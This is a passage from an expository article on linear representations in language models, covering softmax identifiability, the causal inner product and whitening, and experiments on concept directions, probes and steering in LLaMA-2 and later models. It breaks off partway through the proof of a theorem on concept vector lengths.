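# Concepts as vectors in the last layer of language models

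## How the last layer of a language model chooses a word

A large language model is a neural network that computes, for a given text, the probability of every word that could come next. Before the final step, the network has turned the whole text into a single vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. It then compares this vector with a stored vector of the same length for each word in its vocabulary, and the better the match, the higher the word's probability. Whatever the network has computed about the text can affect the next word only through this comparison, so researchers studying how models encode meaning have looked closely at how these vectors are positioned relative to one another.

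Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* that a concept such as "animal" corresponds to a vector with its own direction and length, and that the vectors for animal, mammal and dog are arranged in a way that reflects the hierarchy of their meanings. Judging this claim requires knowing what the last layer computes and how much about the vectors that computation leaves undetermined.

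### From text to probabilities

A model's vocabulary consists of tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. Meta's LLaMA-2 has about 32,000 tokens and Google's Gemma has about 256,000. For simplicity, "word" here means a token. This excludes words that the vocabulary splits into several tokens, because they have no single stored vector.

The model has two parts for present purposes. The first is the stack of transformer layers, which maps an input text x to the **text vector** λ(x), the output of the final layer at the last position of the input. The second is a table that holds a **word vector** γ(y) for every token y. (The literature calls these the context embedding and the unembedding.) Training sets both. The dot product of the text vector with a word vector is that word's **logit**, and the **softmax** turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating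 each one and dividing by the total:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y'))}$$

Suppose the vocabulary has three words and the vectors have two coordinates. The text "Long live the" has the vector (2, 1). The word vectors are (1, 1) for "king", (1, 0) for "queen" and (−1, 1) for "table". The logit of "king" is 2·1 + 1·1 = 3, and the logits of "queen" and "table" are 2 and −1. Exponentiating the logits gives 20.09, 7.39 and 0.37. Dividing each by their sum, 27.84, gives probabilities of about 0.721, 0.265 and 0.013.

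Only differences between logits matter for this result. "King" is e³⁻² ≈ 2.7 times as likely as "queen" because its logit is higher by one, and it would be 2.7 times as likely if the two logits were 103 and 102. In general

$$\log \frac{P(y_1 \mid x)}{P(y_0 \mid x)} = \lambda(x)^\top \big(\gamma(y_1) - \gamma(y_0)\big)$$

so the difference between two word vectors is what decides between the two words. Most of the geometry of concepts concerns such differences.

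*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) shows that decoder-only transformers, such as LLaMA and Gemma, fit this softmax form. The form describes only the last layer. Representations in earlier layers are not multiplied directly by the stored word vectors, so theorems based on the softmax do not apply to those layers without further argument.

### What the probabilities leave open

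Quite different vectors can produce exactly the same probabilities. Take any invertible matrix A and any fixed vector β. Replace every word vector γ(y) by Aγ(y) + β, and every text vector λ(x) by A⁻ᵀλ(x), where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A, transposed. The new logit is

$$(A^{-\top}\lambda)^\top (A\gamma + \beta) = \lambda^\top A^{-1}A\gamma + \lambda^\top A^{-1}\beta = \lambda^\top\gamma + c(x)$$

The matrix cancels, so each new logit is the old logit plus a number c(x) that depends on the text but is the same for every word. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax output.

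The three-word model shows how much this changes. Let A send (a, b) to (a + b, b), which slants the plane sideways. We then subtract the new vector for "king" from all three word vectors, so that "king" is at the origin.

| | Original | After applying A | After also moving the origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text vector | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| "king" | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 0) |
| "queen" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
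| "table" | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−2, 0) |
| Logits | 3, 2, −1 | 3, 2, −1 | 0, −1, −4 |
| Probabilities | 0.721, 0.265, 0.013 | the same | the same |
| Angle between king→queen and king→table | 90° | 45° | 45° |
| Length of "king" | 1.41 | 2.24 | 0 |

These three models give the same outputs for every text, but only in the first model is the step from "king" to "queen" at right angles to the step from "king" to "table". Models with the same outputs can also give "king" a vector of any length, including zero.

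Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that the training objective depends on the vectors only through the softmax probabilities, so it determines the word vectors at best up to an invertible matrix A and a shift. Ordinary Euclidean angles between word vectors therefore have no obvious meaning. Measuring lengths and angles requires choosing an inner product, a rule that assigns a number to each pair of vectors and so defines how long a vector is and when two vectors are perpendicular. The lengths of the word vectors also depend on the choice of origin. The dot product in the logit can't serve as this inner product, because it pairs a text vector with a word vector, while an inner product has to compare two word vectors. Text vectors and word vectors belong to different spaces, which transform in opposite ways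 (one by A, the other by A⁻ᵀ). Park, Choe and Veitch propose the causal inner product, which makes concepts that can vary independently perpendicular.

Marconato and colleagues study the converse question of how different two models' vectors can be if the models give identical next-word probabilities for every text. When the two models have the same number of dimensions and a diversity condition holds, an invertible linear map relates their vectors, as earlier work had established. The condition requires that the text vectors span the whole space, and that the word vectors do too after one subtracts the vector of a fixed pivot word (as in the last column of the table). Because a linear map keeps straight lines straight, under these conditions the straight lines in the space are not an accident of the particular model.

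Without the condition, an invertible linear map relates only the parts of the vectors that contribute to the dot products. If the differences between word vectors all lie in a plane, for instance, the part of a text vector perpendicular to that plane does not affect any probability, and two equivalent models can differ completely in that part. The analysis places no restrictions on the text-to-vector function, so it describes what the probabilities alone determine. A real transformer of fixed design may not be able to realise every A.

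An invertible matrix and a shift keep straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel. Under suitable conditions, the step from "easy" to "easiest" can therefore be parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" in every equivalent model, which makes the parallelism a fact about how the model behaves. Angles between steps, and the relative lengths of steps that aren't parallel, can't be facts of this kind until someone chooses an inner product.

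Training produces one particular set of weights, and the Euclidean angles in those weights are definite and can be studied. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) accept this in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, but they argue that if an angle changes under a transformation that leaves the model's function unchanged, it is a property of those weights and the procedure that produced them. Anyone who wants to generalise from such an angle has to show that it stays stable across random seeds and training runs, which they say researchers rarely do. This seems right, and it leaves researchers two reasonable options. They can justify an inner product by some principle, or show that training reliably favours one.

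Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) take a more radical approach in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*. They see little reason to expect the representation space to have a flat or Euclidean geometry. They measure the distance between two text vectors by how much the resulting next-word distributions differ, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions. A and β don't change the probabilities, so they don't change this distance either. The drawback is that the same step can count as long or short depending on where in the space it starts.

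### What counts as a concept

In the 2025 paper, Park and colleagues define a concept as a latent variable, meaning one that is not directly observed. The text influences this variable, which in turn influences the next word. After "Long live the", the next word will probably name a monarch, who could be male or female. The monarch's sex is a concept in this sense, because setting it to "female" changes the likely word from "king" to "queen". The 2023 paper describes the idea more simply as "any factor of variation that can be changed in isolation".

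Under this definition, a concept describes what the next word is likely to be. "The vet bandaged the paw of the" names no species, but the next word is very likely to be an animal. "The dog fell asleep on the" is about an animal, but the next word is likely to be "sofa" or "floor". The concept "animal" should therefore be strong in the last layer for the first text and weak for the second. Readers who expect the concept to track the topic of the passage will misread the experiments.

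Some concepts, called binary contrasts, oppose two values, like male and female, and have natural word pairs such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". Others, called binary features, are attributes that a word has or lacks, such as being an animal. These have no natural word pairs; "dog", for example, has no obvious non-animal counterpart. The 2023 paper handles only binary contrasts that have natural word pairs. It also assumes that a word determines the concept's value with certainty, as "king" implies male. This assumption holds less well for an ambiguous word like "seal", which may or may not refer to an animal.

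The analyst chooses the variable that defines a concept, so whether the network's vectors represent that concept in a simple way is an empirical question.

### King, queen and the linear representation hypothesis

The best-known evidence that vectors might represent concepts is older than transformers. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) trained a recurrent neural network, an earlier kind of language model, on 320 million words of broadcast news. They found that the vectors it learned for pairs of words in the same relation tend to differ by roughly the same amount and in the same direction. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector very close to the one for "queen". On 8,000 grammatical analogies such as "see is to saw as return is to …", this method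 found the right word in almost 40% of cases with their largest vectors, while random guessing would be right in a small fraction of a percent.

The arithmetic works less well than its reputation suggests. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, point out that the standard software prevents the method from returning any of the three words in the question. When they removed this restriction, accuracy on a standard analogy test fell from 0.74 to 0.21 for a widely used set of word vectors trained on Google News. In most of the failures, the method returned the second word of the question, for example answering "man is to king as woman is to what?" with "king". Accuracy also depends on the test used. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, report that GloVe, another popular set of word vectors, scored 75%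 on one collection of analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

The differences may still be roughly parallel, but the added step is often too small, or points too far from the right direction, to bring the result closer to the target than to the starting word.

Another difference is that these early vectors come from the input layer, where the model looks words up, while the word vectors γ(y) come from the output layer, where it scores them. In the output layer, the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king", multiplied with the text vector, gives the log-odds of "queen" over "king". If the difference between "woman" and "man" points the same way, then any change to the text vector that raises the odds of "queen" over "king" also raises the odds of "woman" over "man".

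The **linear representation hypothesis** generalises from such cases. Loosely stated, it is the claim that models represent concepts linearly, usually as directions in a representation space. Lee and colleagues trace the term's current popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. They count 16 papers that had used the phrase by the end of 2023 and 612 by December 2025. Versions of the hypothesis differ mainly in whether they cover all the features a network uses or only some. Many of the papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method and do not test it.

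### Directions and vectors

A vector has both a direction and a length, as in "three kilometres north", but for binary contrasts the theory determines only the direction. In the 2025 paper's starting definition, a vector represents a binary concept if adding any positive multiple of it to the text vector makes the concept more probable and leaves the probabilities of independent concepts unchanged. If a vector passes this test, so does any positive multiple of it, and Park and colleagues conclude that the representation is "merely a direction". The analogy experiments could not have revealed more about length, because Mikolov and colleagues scaled every word vector to length one before doing the arithmetic.

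This matters little for a single contrast, but it becomes a problem when combining concepts, because directions without lengths cannot be added. One kilometre north plus one kilometre east leads north-east, while one kilometre north plus ten east leads almost due east, so "north plus east" without distances does not specify a direction. Similarly, one cannot say that "bird" is "animal" plus something specific to birds, or ask what is left of "mammal" after subtracting "animal", unless each of these concepts has a length. A **concept vector** is a **concept direction** with a definite length added, and Park and colleagues claim that binary features such as "animal" have such a length.

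That claim is open to question because, as described above, the probabilities determine neither an inner product nor an origin. The length of the vector for "animal" depends on how one chooses both, as does any right angle between that vector and the difference between "mammal" and "bird". Perhaps training on text does arrange the word vectors by meaning, and a well-chosen inner product makes the arrangement visible. Or perhaps, in a space with thousands of dimensions, choosing the inner product would produce similar shapes from almost any collection of words.

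## Concepts as directions and the inner product that compares them

Researchers use "linear representation" in at least three senses. In the king and queen analogy, it means that the differences between paired word vectors point the same way. It can also mean that a linear classifier, or **probe**, can predict a concept from the text vector, such as whether the next word will be French or English. Or it can mean that adding a fixed vector to the text vector, called **steering**, changes one concept without changing others.

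A direction can have some of these properties without the others. A probe for French could rely on something that merely accompanies French in its training data, such as a topic, and adding the probe's weights to a text vector might then change the topic as well as the language. In the 2023 paper, Park and colleagues define each sense precisely. They prove that in the last layer, a direction shared by word pairs yields a probe, and that a suitable inner product turns this direction into a steering vector.

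### Counterfactual pairs

Their definitions start from **counterfactual pairs**, which are pairs of words that differ in the value of one concept and in nothing else. "King" and "queen" are such a pair for a person's sex. Park and colleagues write this concept as male⇒female, because the order fixes the sign: the step from "king" to "queen" is positive and the reverse step is negative. A concept W has a direction γ̄_W among the word vectors if every counterfactual pair (y₀, y₁) satisfies

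$$\gamma(y_1) - \gamma(y_0) = \alpha\,\bar\gamma_W, \qquad \alpha > 0$$

The number α can differ from pair to pair. The step from "king" to "queen" may be longer than the step from "roi" to "reine" (the French words for king and queen), as long as the two steps are parallel.

Two concepts are **causally separable** if each can take any of its values, whatever the value of the other. Language and sex are causally separable because all four combinations exist: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because a word can't be both French and Russian.

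With the log-odds formula given earlier, it takes one line to prove that a concept direction works as a probe:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = \lambda(x)^\top\big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big) = \alpha\,\lambda(x)^\top\bar\gamma_W$$

If we know that the next word is one of the two words in a pair, a linear classifier with weights γ̄_W can predict which. The same weights work for every pair, and only the steepness α changes. A probe trained on text can learn different weights. For example, if French text were disproportionately about men, the probe could use that correlation, whereas a direction computed from word pairs would not contain it.

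Steering requires a direction among the text vectors. Consider the texts "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". Moving from one to the other should change the odds that the next word is female, and should not change the odds for any causally separable concept, such as language. If the differences between all such pairs of text vectors are parallel, their common direction λ̄_W represents the concept on the text side. Park and colleagues prove that λ̄_W has a positive dot product with the concept's own word-side direction, and a dot product of zero with the word-side direction γ̄_Z of any separable concept Z:

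$$\bar\lambda_W^\top\bar\gamma_W > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar\lambda_W^\top\bar\gamma_Z = 0$$

Adding a multiple of λ̄_W to the text vector therefore raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and leaves the log-odds of "roi" over "king" unchanged. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), which builds on this framework, calls the second property causal selectivity.

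The word-side and text-side directions for a concept are generally different. Suppose a model with two-dimensional vectors stores "king" at (0, 0), "queen" at (2, 0), "roi" at (1, 1) and "reine" at (3, 1). The step for sex is (2, 0) in both languages, and the step for language is (1, 1) for both sexes. Adding (2, 0) to the text vector raises the logit of "queen" over "king" by 4, but it also raises the logit of "roi" over "king" by 2, so the output becomes more French as well as more female. Adding (2, −2) also raises "queen" over "king" by 4, but leaves "roi" level with "king". The word-side direction, (2, 0), is right for reading the concept of sex, but changing sex without changing language requires adding (2, −2).

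### An inner product from the vocabulary

The **causal inner product** is an inner product under which any two causally separable concepts are perpendicular. Write it as uᵀMv for a symmetric positive definite matrix M. Then γ̄_WᵀMγ̄_Z is zero for every Z that is separable from W, and γ̄_WᵀMγ̄_W is positive. These are the same two conditions that λ̄_W satisfies. If there are enough separable concepts for their directions, together with that of W, to span the space, only one direction can satisfy the conditions, so

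$$\bar\lambda_W = M\,\bar\gamma_W$$

An experimenter can therefore get a steering vector by finding a concept direction from word pairs and multiplying it by M. This avoids having to find pairs of texts that differ in exactly one concept, which is difficult in practice.

Converting a probe into a steering vector requires a choice of inner product. Yao and colleagues prove that the only fixed conversion rule that stays consistent under every invertible change of coordinates is the one that maps every probe to zero. Code that stores both as lists of 4,096 numbers and substitutes one for the other implicitly uses the Euclidean inner product.

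In principle, one could find M by estimating the directions of thousands of concepts and solving for an inner product that makes all the separable ones perpendicular. Park and colleagues consider this infeasible and instead assume that separable concepts are roughly independent across the vocabulary. For example, learning that a word drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary is French should tell you little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption applies to the list of words, where each counts once, and language and sex might well be correlated in running text.

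To derive M from this assumption, suppose there are d mutually separable concepts, where d is the number of coordinates. Scale their directions to length one under M and put them in the columns of a matrix G. Because the columns are perpendicular under M, GᵀMG = I, and therefore M⁻¹ = GGᵀ. Each word has a score on each concept, which is the dot product of its vector with the concept's text-side direction. If scores on different concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, then Cov(γ) = GD⁻¹Gᵀ, where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors and the diagonal matrix D⁻¹ lists the variances of the scores. If every variance is one, the two expressions coincide, and

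$$\langle u, v\rangle_C = u^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,v$$

An equivalent procedure is to transform the word vectors once and then use ordinary Euclidean geometry. This is **whitening**:

$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\big(\gamma(y) - \mathbb{E}[\gamma]\big)$$

The formula subtracts the average word vector E[γ] and then rescales the word vectors so that they have equal variance in every direction. The inverse rescaling, by Cov(γ)^(1/2), applies to text vectors. After both changes, the word-side and text-side directions of a concept are the same.

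For the four-word model, the covariance matrix has rows (1.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 5). Multiplying the inverse by the step (2, 0) gives (2, −2), the clean steering vector from before. Whitening turns the slanted parallelogram into a square, up to a rotation, which doesn't change lengths or angles.

| | Original | Whitened |
|---|---|---|
| "king" | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) |
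| "queen" | (2, 0) | (1, −1) |
| "roi" | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| "reine" | (3, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Length of king→queen | 2 | 2 |
| Length of king→roi | 1.41 | 2 |
| Angle between the two steps | 45° | 90° |

The whitened angles are the same in every equivalent model, which removes the main problem with Euclidean angles. If we replace each word vector γ by Aγ + β, the covariance becomes A Cov(γ) Aᵀ, and the two changes cancel in the inner product.

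The result still depends on which words are in the vocabulary. If we delete "reine" from the example, being French and being female become correlated among the remaining three words, and the whitened angle between the two steps falls from 90° to 60°. Real vocabularies have such gaps. For example, LLaMA-2's tokenizer splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so the word has no vector of its own.

A second weakness is that the assumption leaves M partly undetermined. Requiring separable concepts to be perpendicular fixes all but d of the numbers in M, which leaves 4,096 free for LLaMA-2. Park and colleagues fix these by setting every variance to one, but acknowledge that they have no principle for this choice. In the four-word example, other permitted choices would produce a rectangle instead of a square, which would change the angle between the sides and the diagonal from "king" to "reine".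 The choice therefore affects all comparisons of length between different concepts, and all angles except the right angles between separable concepts.

### The experiments on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested these ideas on the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, whose vectors have 4,096 coordinates. Of their 27 concepts, 22 came from the Bigger Analogy Test Set, a standard collection of word pairs, including verb forms, plurals, comparatives, and countries and their capitals. Four were language contrasts such as English⇒French, and the last paired common words with rarer synonyms ("bad" and "terrible"). They kept only pairs in which both words were single tokens, which left between 4 pairs (for "he" and "his") and 63 (for singular and plural nouns) per concept.

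For each concept, they estimated the direction by averaging the differences over all pairs. They then checked whether each pair pointed that way, leaving that pair out of the average so that it couldn't influence the direction it was tested against. For comparison, they projected the differences within 100,000 random word pairs onto the same direction. The real pairs were substantially better aligned than the random ones for 26 of the 27 concepts.

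The exception was the relation between a thing and one of its parts, such as "bus" and "seats". Its 13 pairs did not share a direction. The pairs of a thing and its colour, such as "ant" and "black", did share one, although that relation hardly seems more regular. This may be because colour words resemble one another, so every step from a thing to its colour ends in the same region of the space, while words for parts have no common region. If so, some of the 26 successes may reflect a difference between two classes of words (things and colours, countries and capitals) more than a relation between each word and its partner.

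Park and colleagues next tested whether separable concepts are perpendicular. Most of the 27 directions were nearly perpendicular to each other under the estimated causal inner product, with larger overlaps among the ten verb concepts and among the four language contrasts. They interpret these overlaps as semantic similarity. But part of the pattern would arise whatever the vectors represent, because many of these contrasts share an endpoint. For example, English⇒French and French⇒German both involve French. If three points are equally far apart, two steps that share a point have an absolute cosine of 0.5. The same applies to the six contrasts that connect the four basic forms of a verb.

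The direction from lower-case to capitalised words also overlapped with every language contrast except French⇒Spanish. French and Spanish have similar rules for capital letters, while German capitalises all nouns and English only proper ones. Because the capitalisation contrast shares no endpoint with the language contrasts, this overlap is more informative and seems to reflect a real property of the languages.

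The ordinary Euclidean inner product worked surprisingly well on LLaMA-2, where it also made most separable concepts perpendicular. Whitening still helped. Before whitening, the direction from common to rare words overlapped with many unrelated concepts, and English⇒French barely overlapped with other contrasts involving French. For Gemma-2B, a small Google model, the Euclidean inner product failed to capture the semantic structure, but the causal inner product captured it. Park and colleagues suggest that the origin matters in Gemma because the model uses the same vectors to read words in and to score them at the end.

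One test of the concept directions as probes used 218 French and 214 Spanish contexts from Wikipedia. The French⇒Spanish direction separated the text vectors of the two groups, and the male⇒female direction did not. This is good evidence because the French⇒Spanish direction was estimated only from word pairs in the stored vocabulary, not from text vectors of natural passages like those in the test.

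The steering experiment tested the male⇒female steering vector, multiplied by up to 0.4, on 15 ChatGPT-generated texts for which LLaMA-2's most likely next word was "king". As the strength increased, the log-odds of "queen" over "king" rose, while those of "King" over "king" stayed nearly constant. After "Long live the", the most likely word changed from "king" to "queen" at a strength of 0.2. At 0.4, "king" was no longer in the top five, which now included "lady" and "woman". The results were less clear for other texts. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most likely word at 0.4 was "woman", with "queen" second.

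Adding a vector v in the last layer changes the log-odds between two words by vᵀ(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)), which doesn't depend on the text. The log-odds therefore shift by exactly the same amount for all 15 texts, so the texts aren't 15 independent tests. The experiment measures how the male⇒female direction relates to the words "king", "queen" and "King". The texts affect only the starting odds, and therefore which word ends up most likely.

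### Pairs that differ in more than one respect

The definition requires a pair of words to differ in only one concept, but few real pairs do. Nguyen and Leng (2025) observe in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that "king" and "queen" also contrast words beginning with k and words beginning with q, as well as neighbouring cards in a deck. A token can also be part of other words. In LLaMA-2, the tokens for the French words "bas" and "est" also occur in "basalt" and "estuary", so the same vectors are used in both cases. Park and colleagues say that this adds a lot of noise that they cannot remove.

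Averaging over pairs partly solves this problem. "Actor" and "actress" don't differ in their first letter or in their rank in a card game, so accidental differences tend to cancel and the shared one remains. This works better for the concepts with 30 or more pairs than for male⇒female, which has 11, or for adding "un-" to an adjective, which has 5. Averaging doesn't remove a difference that recurs in most of the pairs. If the second word is usually rarer, for example, the average will also include the difference in rarity. The overlaps with the common⇒rare direction in the unwhitened LLaMA-2 vectors suggest that this may happen. They decline after whitening, which suggests that the causal inner product compensates for some of it.

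### How much a right angle proves

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a different objection. It points out that the definition of the causal inner product permits an inner product under which all distinct concepts are perpendicular, and that whitening does make almost everything almost perpendicular.

An inner product that erases all relationships between concepts would satisfy the definition, because the definition requires separable concepts to be perpendicular and places no condition on other pairs. Such an inner product exists for any list of concepts whose directions are linearly independent. Given 27 such directions in a space with 4,096 coordinates, one can always construct an inner product that makes every pair perpendicular, whether the directions represent grammatical concepts or random lists of words. No inner product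 can do this for all vectors, since a nonzero vector is never perpendicular to twice itself.

Park and colleagues computed their inner product from all 32,000 word vectors without using the 27 concepts, so it could have failed to make the concepts perpendicular. It also left overlaps where one would expect them, as with capital letters. This answers the worry about the definition but not the one about whitening, because random directions in a space this large are also nearly perpendicular. Lee and colleagues report that this observation has weakened the claim that the right angles between separable concepts reflect their meaning. The concepts that fail to be perpendicular are therefore the informative part of such an experiment.

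Park and colleagues also checked their main assumption by plotting the scores of all 32,000 tokens on pairs of concepts. The scores were uncorrelated for separable concepts and correlated for others. With M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, the covariance between a word's scores on W and Z equals γ̄_WᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_Z, the causal inner product of the two directions. The plots therefore show the same quantities as the table of right angles, so they don't independently support the assumption.

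### Concepts without word pairs

Many concepts that researchers care about have no counterfactual pairs. Nguyen and Leng note, for example, that no single word makes the statement "The earth is flat" false. They instead compare whole prompts, using pairs in which one prompt has the property and the other lacks it, such as a question with a correct answer and the same question with an incorrect one. For each pair, they subtract the model's internal vector for one prompt from its vector for the other.

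They then treat these differences as noisy observations of a single direction. More precisely, they assume a "canonical" space in which each concept is a unit vector, and a map Ψ from the model's vectors into this space. After mapping and scaling to length one, the differences follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve on the surface of a sphere, centred on the true direction. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the centre is the sum of the scaled differences. Translated back into the model's own space, the concept direction is proportional to

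$$\sum_i \frac{\tilde\lambda_i}{\lVert \Psi\tilde\lambda_i \rVert}$$

where λ̃_i is the difference for the i-th pair. The authors call the method SAND. It resembles the common practice of averaging the differences, except that each pair gets equal weight regardless of the length of its difference.

Nguyen and Leng tested SAND on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions with tempting false answers. They used only six example questions to estimate the direction for truthfulness. Reading truthfulness from the internal vectors of the LLaMA-2 chat models then picked the right answer 59.7% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter model, 56.2% for the 13-billion one and 71.1% for the 70-billion one. Asking the models directly in the standard format gave 31.0%, 35.9% and 29.9%. Most of this gain comes from reading the internal vectors, not from how the direction is found, since an earlier method that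 uses principal component analysis came within one or two percentage points of SAND on each model.

They ran the method with Ψ as the whitening map and again with no map, and the resulting directions were almost identical. They attribute this to the word vectors of these LLaMA-2 models already being spread fairly evenly in all directions, which fits with how well the Euclidean inner product did in the 2023 experiments. A simpler reason to expect little change is that Ψ, in the formula above, affects only how much weight each pair receives, not the direction of any single difference. The result therefore doesn't show that the choice of inner product is unimportant for comparing concepts.

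SAND extends the practical side of the framework to truthfulness and works in earlier layers, but it drops some of the theory. In the 2023 paper, word pairs can refute the claim that a concept has a shared direction, as the pairs for things and their parts did. Nguyen and Leng define a binary concept as a unit vector, so a direction always exists, and whether it represents truthfulness depends on the prompts. If the correct answers in the examples also tended to be longer or more cautious, the direction would partly reflect length or caution.

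### Two tests from 2026

If the causal inner product captures something about meaning, it might help with tasks it wasn't designed for. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested whether it helps carry a concept from one language to another. They took a concept vector computed in one language, moved it into the other language's space, and measured how closely it matched the vector computed there directly. The baseline uses the rotation that best aligns the two spaces. The alternative first whitens each space with the covariance of that language's word vectors, then rotates.

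A covariance matrix consists of a set of directions and the variance along each. As a control, Acharya and colleagues built fake matrices that kept the real variances but replaced the directions with random ones. If the real directions carry meaning, whitening with the real matrices should work better than whitening with the fake ones. Across 17 models and four language pairs, whitening with the real matrices beat the baseline in 50.3% of cases, and whitening with the fake ones did so in 51.0%, a difference well within chance (p = 0.95).

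This is evidence against the covariance's directions being useful in translation, but it bears less directly on the 2023 theory. Park and colleagues claim that separable concepts are perpendicular, which doesn't imply that whitening makes two languages easier to align. Acharya and colleagues also used a different matrix, computed separately for each language's tokens and without subtracting the mean. And their concept vectors appear to come from the text side, since they are differences between final-layer activations. The 2023 framework multiplies text-side vectors by the square root of the covariance, but Acharya and colleagues multiplied by the inverse square root, which is the rule for word vectors. Using the square root would be a fairer test of the theory.

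The study's other main finding fits the theory rather well. In the four models where they compared the two, differences between paired word vectors leaned towards directions in which the vocabulary varies a lot, more than differences between random words did. In all 17 models, concept vectors computed from activations leaned towards directions in which the vocabulary varies little, although the effect was weak in the smaller Llama and OLMoE models. Acharya and colleagues suggest that the network rotates concepts into these low-variance directions during processing. But the 2023 formula λ̄_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W gives reason to expect such a contrast anyway, because multiplying by the inverse covariance shrinks the high-variance parts of a vector and enlarges the low-variance parts.

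Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, stayed closer to the original experiments. They studied the 28 bilingual contrasts among eight languages (English, German, Dutch, Swedish, French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese), plus three other concepts. For each bilingual contrast, they averaged the differences between single-token translations in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Most contrasts had a recognisable direction, but the results were weaker for closely related languages such as Dutch and Swedish.

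Under the causal inner product, most pairs of contrasts with no language in common were nearly perpendicular. Any eight points at roughly equal distances from one another would show the same pattern, and Marinov and colleagues note that whitening in a high-dimensional space can produce it. They therefore concentrate on the exceptions, which follow known relationships between the languages. For instance, the Italian⇒Portuguese direction partly separated French from Spanish Wikipedia text, although that contrast includes neither language. As in LLaMA-2, contrasts involving German overlapped with capitalisation.

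These exceptions are the more convincing result, and they suggest that languages aren't fully separable in the sense of the definition. Italian and Portuguese share many spellings with French and Spanish, so changing a word's language sometimes also changes how it scores on another contrast. It's harder to tell whether the overlap reflects meaning or just spelling, especially since tokens for one language often appear inside the words of another. All eight languages use the Latin alphabet and belong to two branches of one family.

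Marinov and colleagues also added the text-side directions to the text vectors. This shifted the log-odds towards the target language, as it mathematically must when the directions are well estimated, but gave little control over longer generated text. They attribute this to tokenisation and the use of each generated word as input for the next.

### Why directions cannot be added

Adding concepts requires lengths as well as directions, and counterfactual pairs give only directions. In the four-word example, taking the male⇒female and English⇒French steps from "king" leads to "reine" only because all the steps for a given concept have the same length there, but the definition allows the length α to differ from pair to pair. Park and colleagues scale each direction to length one, but this is a convention and doesn't measure how far apart the male and female values are. Whitening can't supply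 this information either, because it relies on the arbitrary choice of equal variances.

A contrast also represents only the change between two values. The step from "king" to "queen" doesn't give "female" a position that can be compared with that of "person" or "monarch". Binary features have no such step to measure. One example, mentioned by Lee and colleagues, is the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge found in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. To cover features such as "animal", Park and colleagues stop relying on pairs in the 2025 paper and try to assign a vector to the attribute itself.

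## What gives a concept vector its length

To give a feature such as "animal" a length, Park and colleagues first put a stronger condition on its direction. Their starting definition requires only that moving along the direction leave independent concepts unchanged, such as the language of the next word. But the contrast between mammals and birds isn't independent of "animal", because nothing can be a bird without being an animal. An "animal" direction can therefore satisfy the definition even if it also favours mammals over birds, which makes it a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

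### A stricter definition

The 2025 paper introduces subordinate concepts to exclude such mixtures. Each value of a concept has a set of words. The value "animal" has "dog", "eagle" and so on, and "not animal" has everything else. A concept is **subordinate** to another if all of its words fall under a single value of the other concept. Mammal⇒bird is subordinate to "animal" because mammals and birds are all animals. The contrast between "stone" and "car" is also subordinate, because both words fall under "not animal". The contrast between "dog" and "stone" is not subordinate, because the two words fall under different values.

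Under the stricter definition, a direction represents "animal" if adding any positive multiple of it to any text vector makes an animal more probable as the next word without changing the probabilities of any separable or subordinate concept. For example, the odds of a mammal against a bird must stay the same. The stricter definition adds no requirement for contrasts with natural word pairs, such as male⇒female, because Park and colleagues treat them as having no subordinate concepts.

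### The magnitude theorem

If a direction satisfies the stricter definition exactly, every animal word has the same dot product with that direction, and every other word has a dot product of zero once we choose a suitable origin.

The proof uses whitened coordinates, where one vector can serve on both the text side and the word side. Let g(y) be the whitened vector of word y, and let u be a vector of length one in the "animal" direction. By the log-odds formula from the first section, adding αu to the text vector changes the log-odds of y₁ over y₀ by

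$$\alpha\,u^\top\big(g(y_1) - g(y_0)\big)$$

The contrast between any two animal words, such as "dog" and "eagle", is a concept with one word on each side, and it is subordinate to "animal". Adding αu therefore can't change the odds of "dog" against "eagle", so the two words have the same dot product with u. Since this holds for every pair, all animal words share one dot product with u. By the same argument, all non-animal words, such as "stone" and "car", share a dot product with u, which we call c. We write c + b for that of the animal words.

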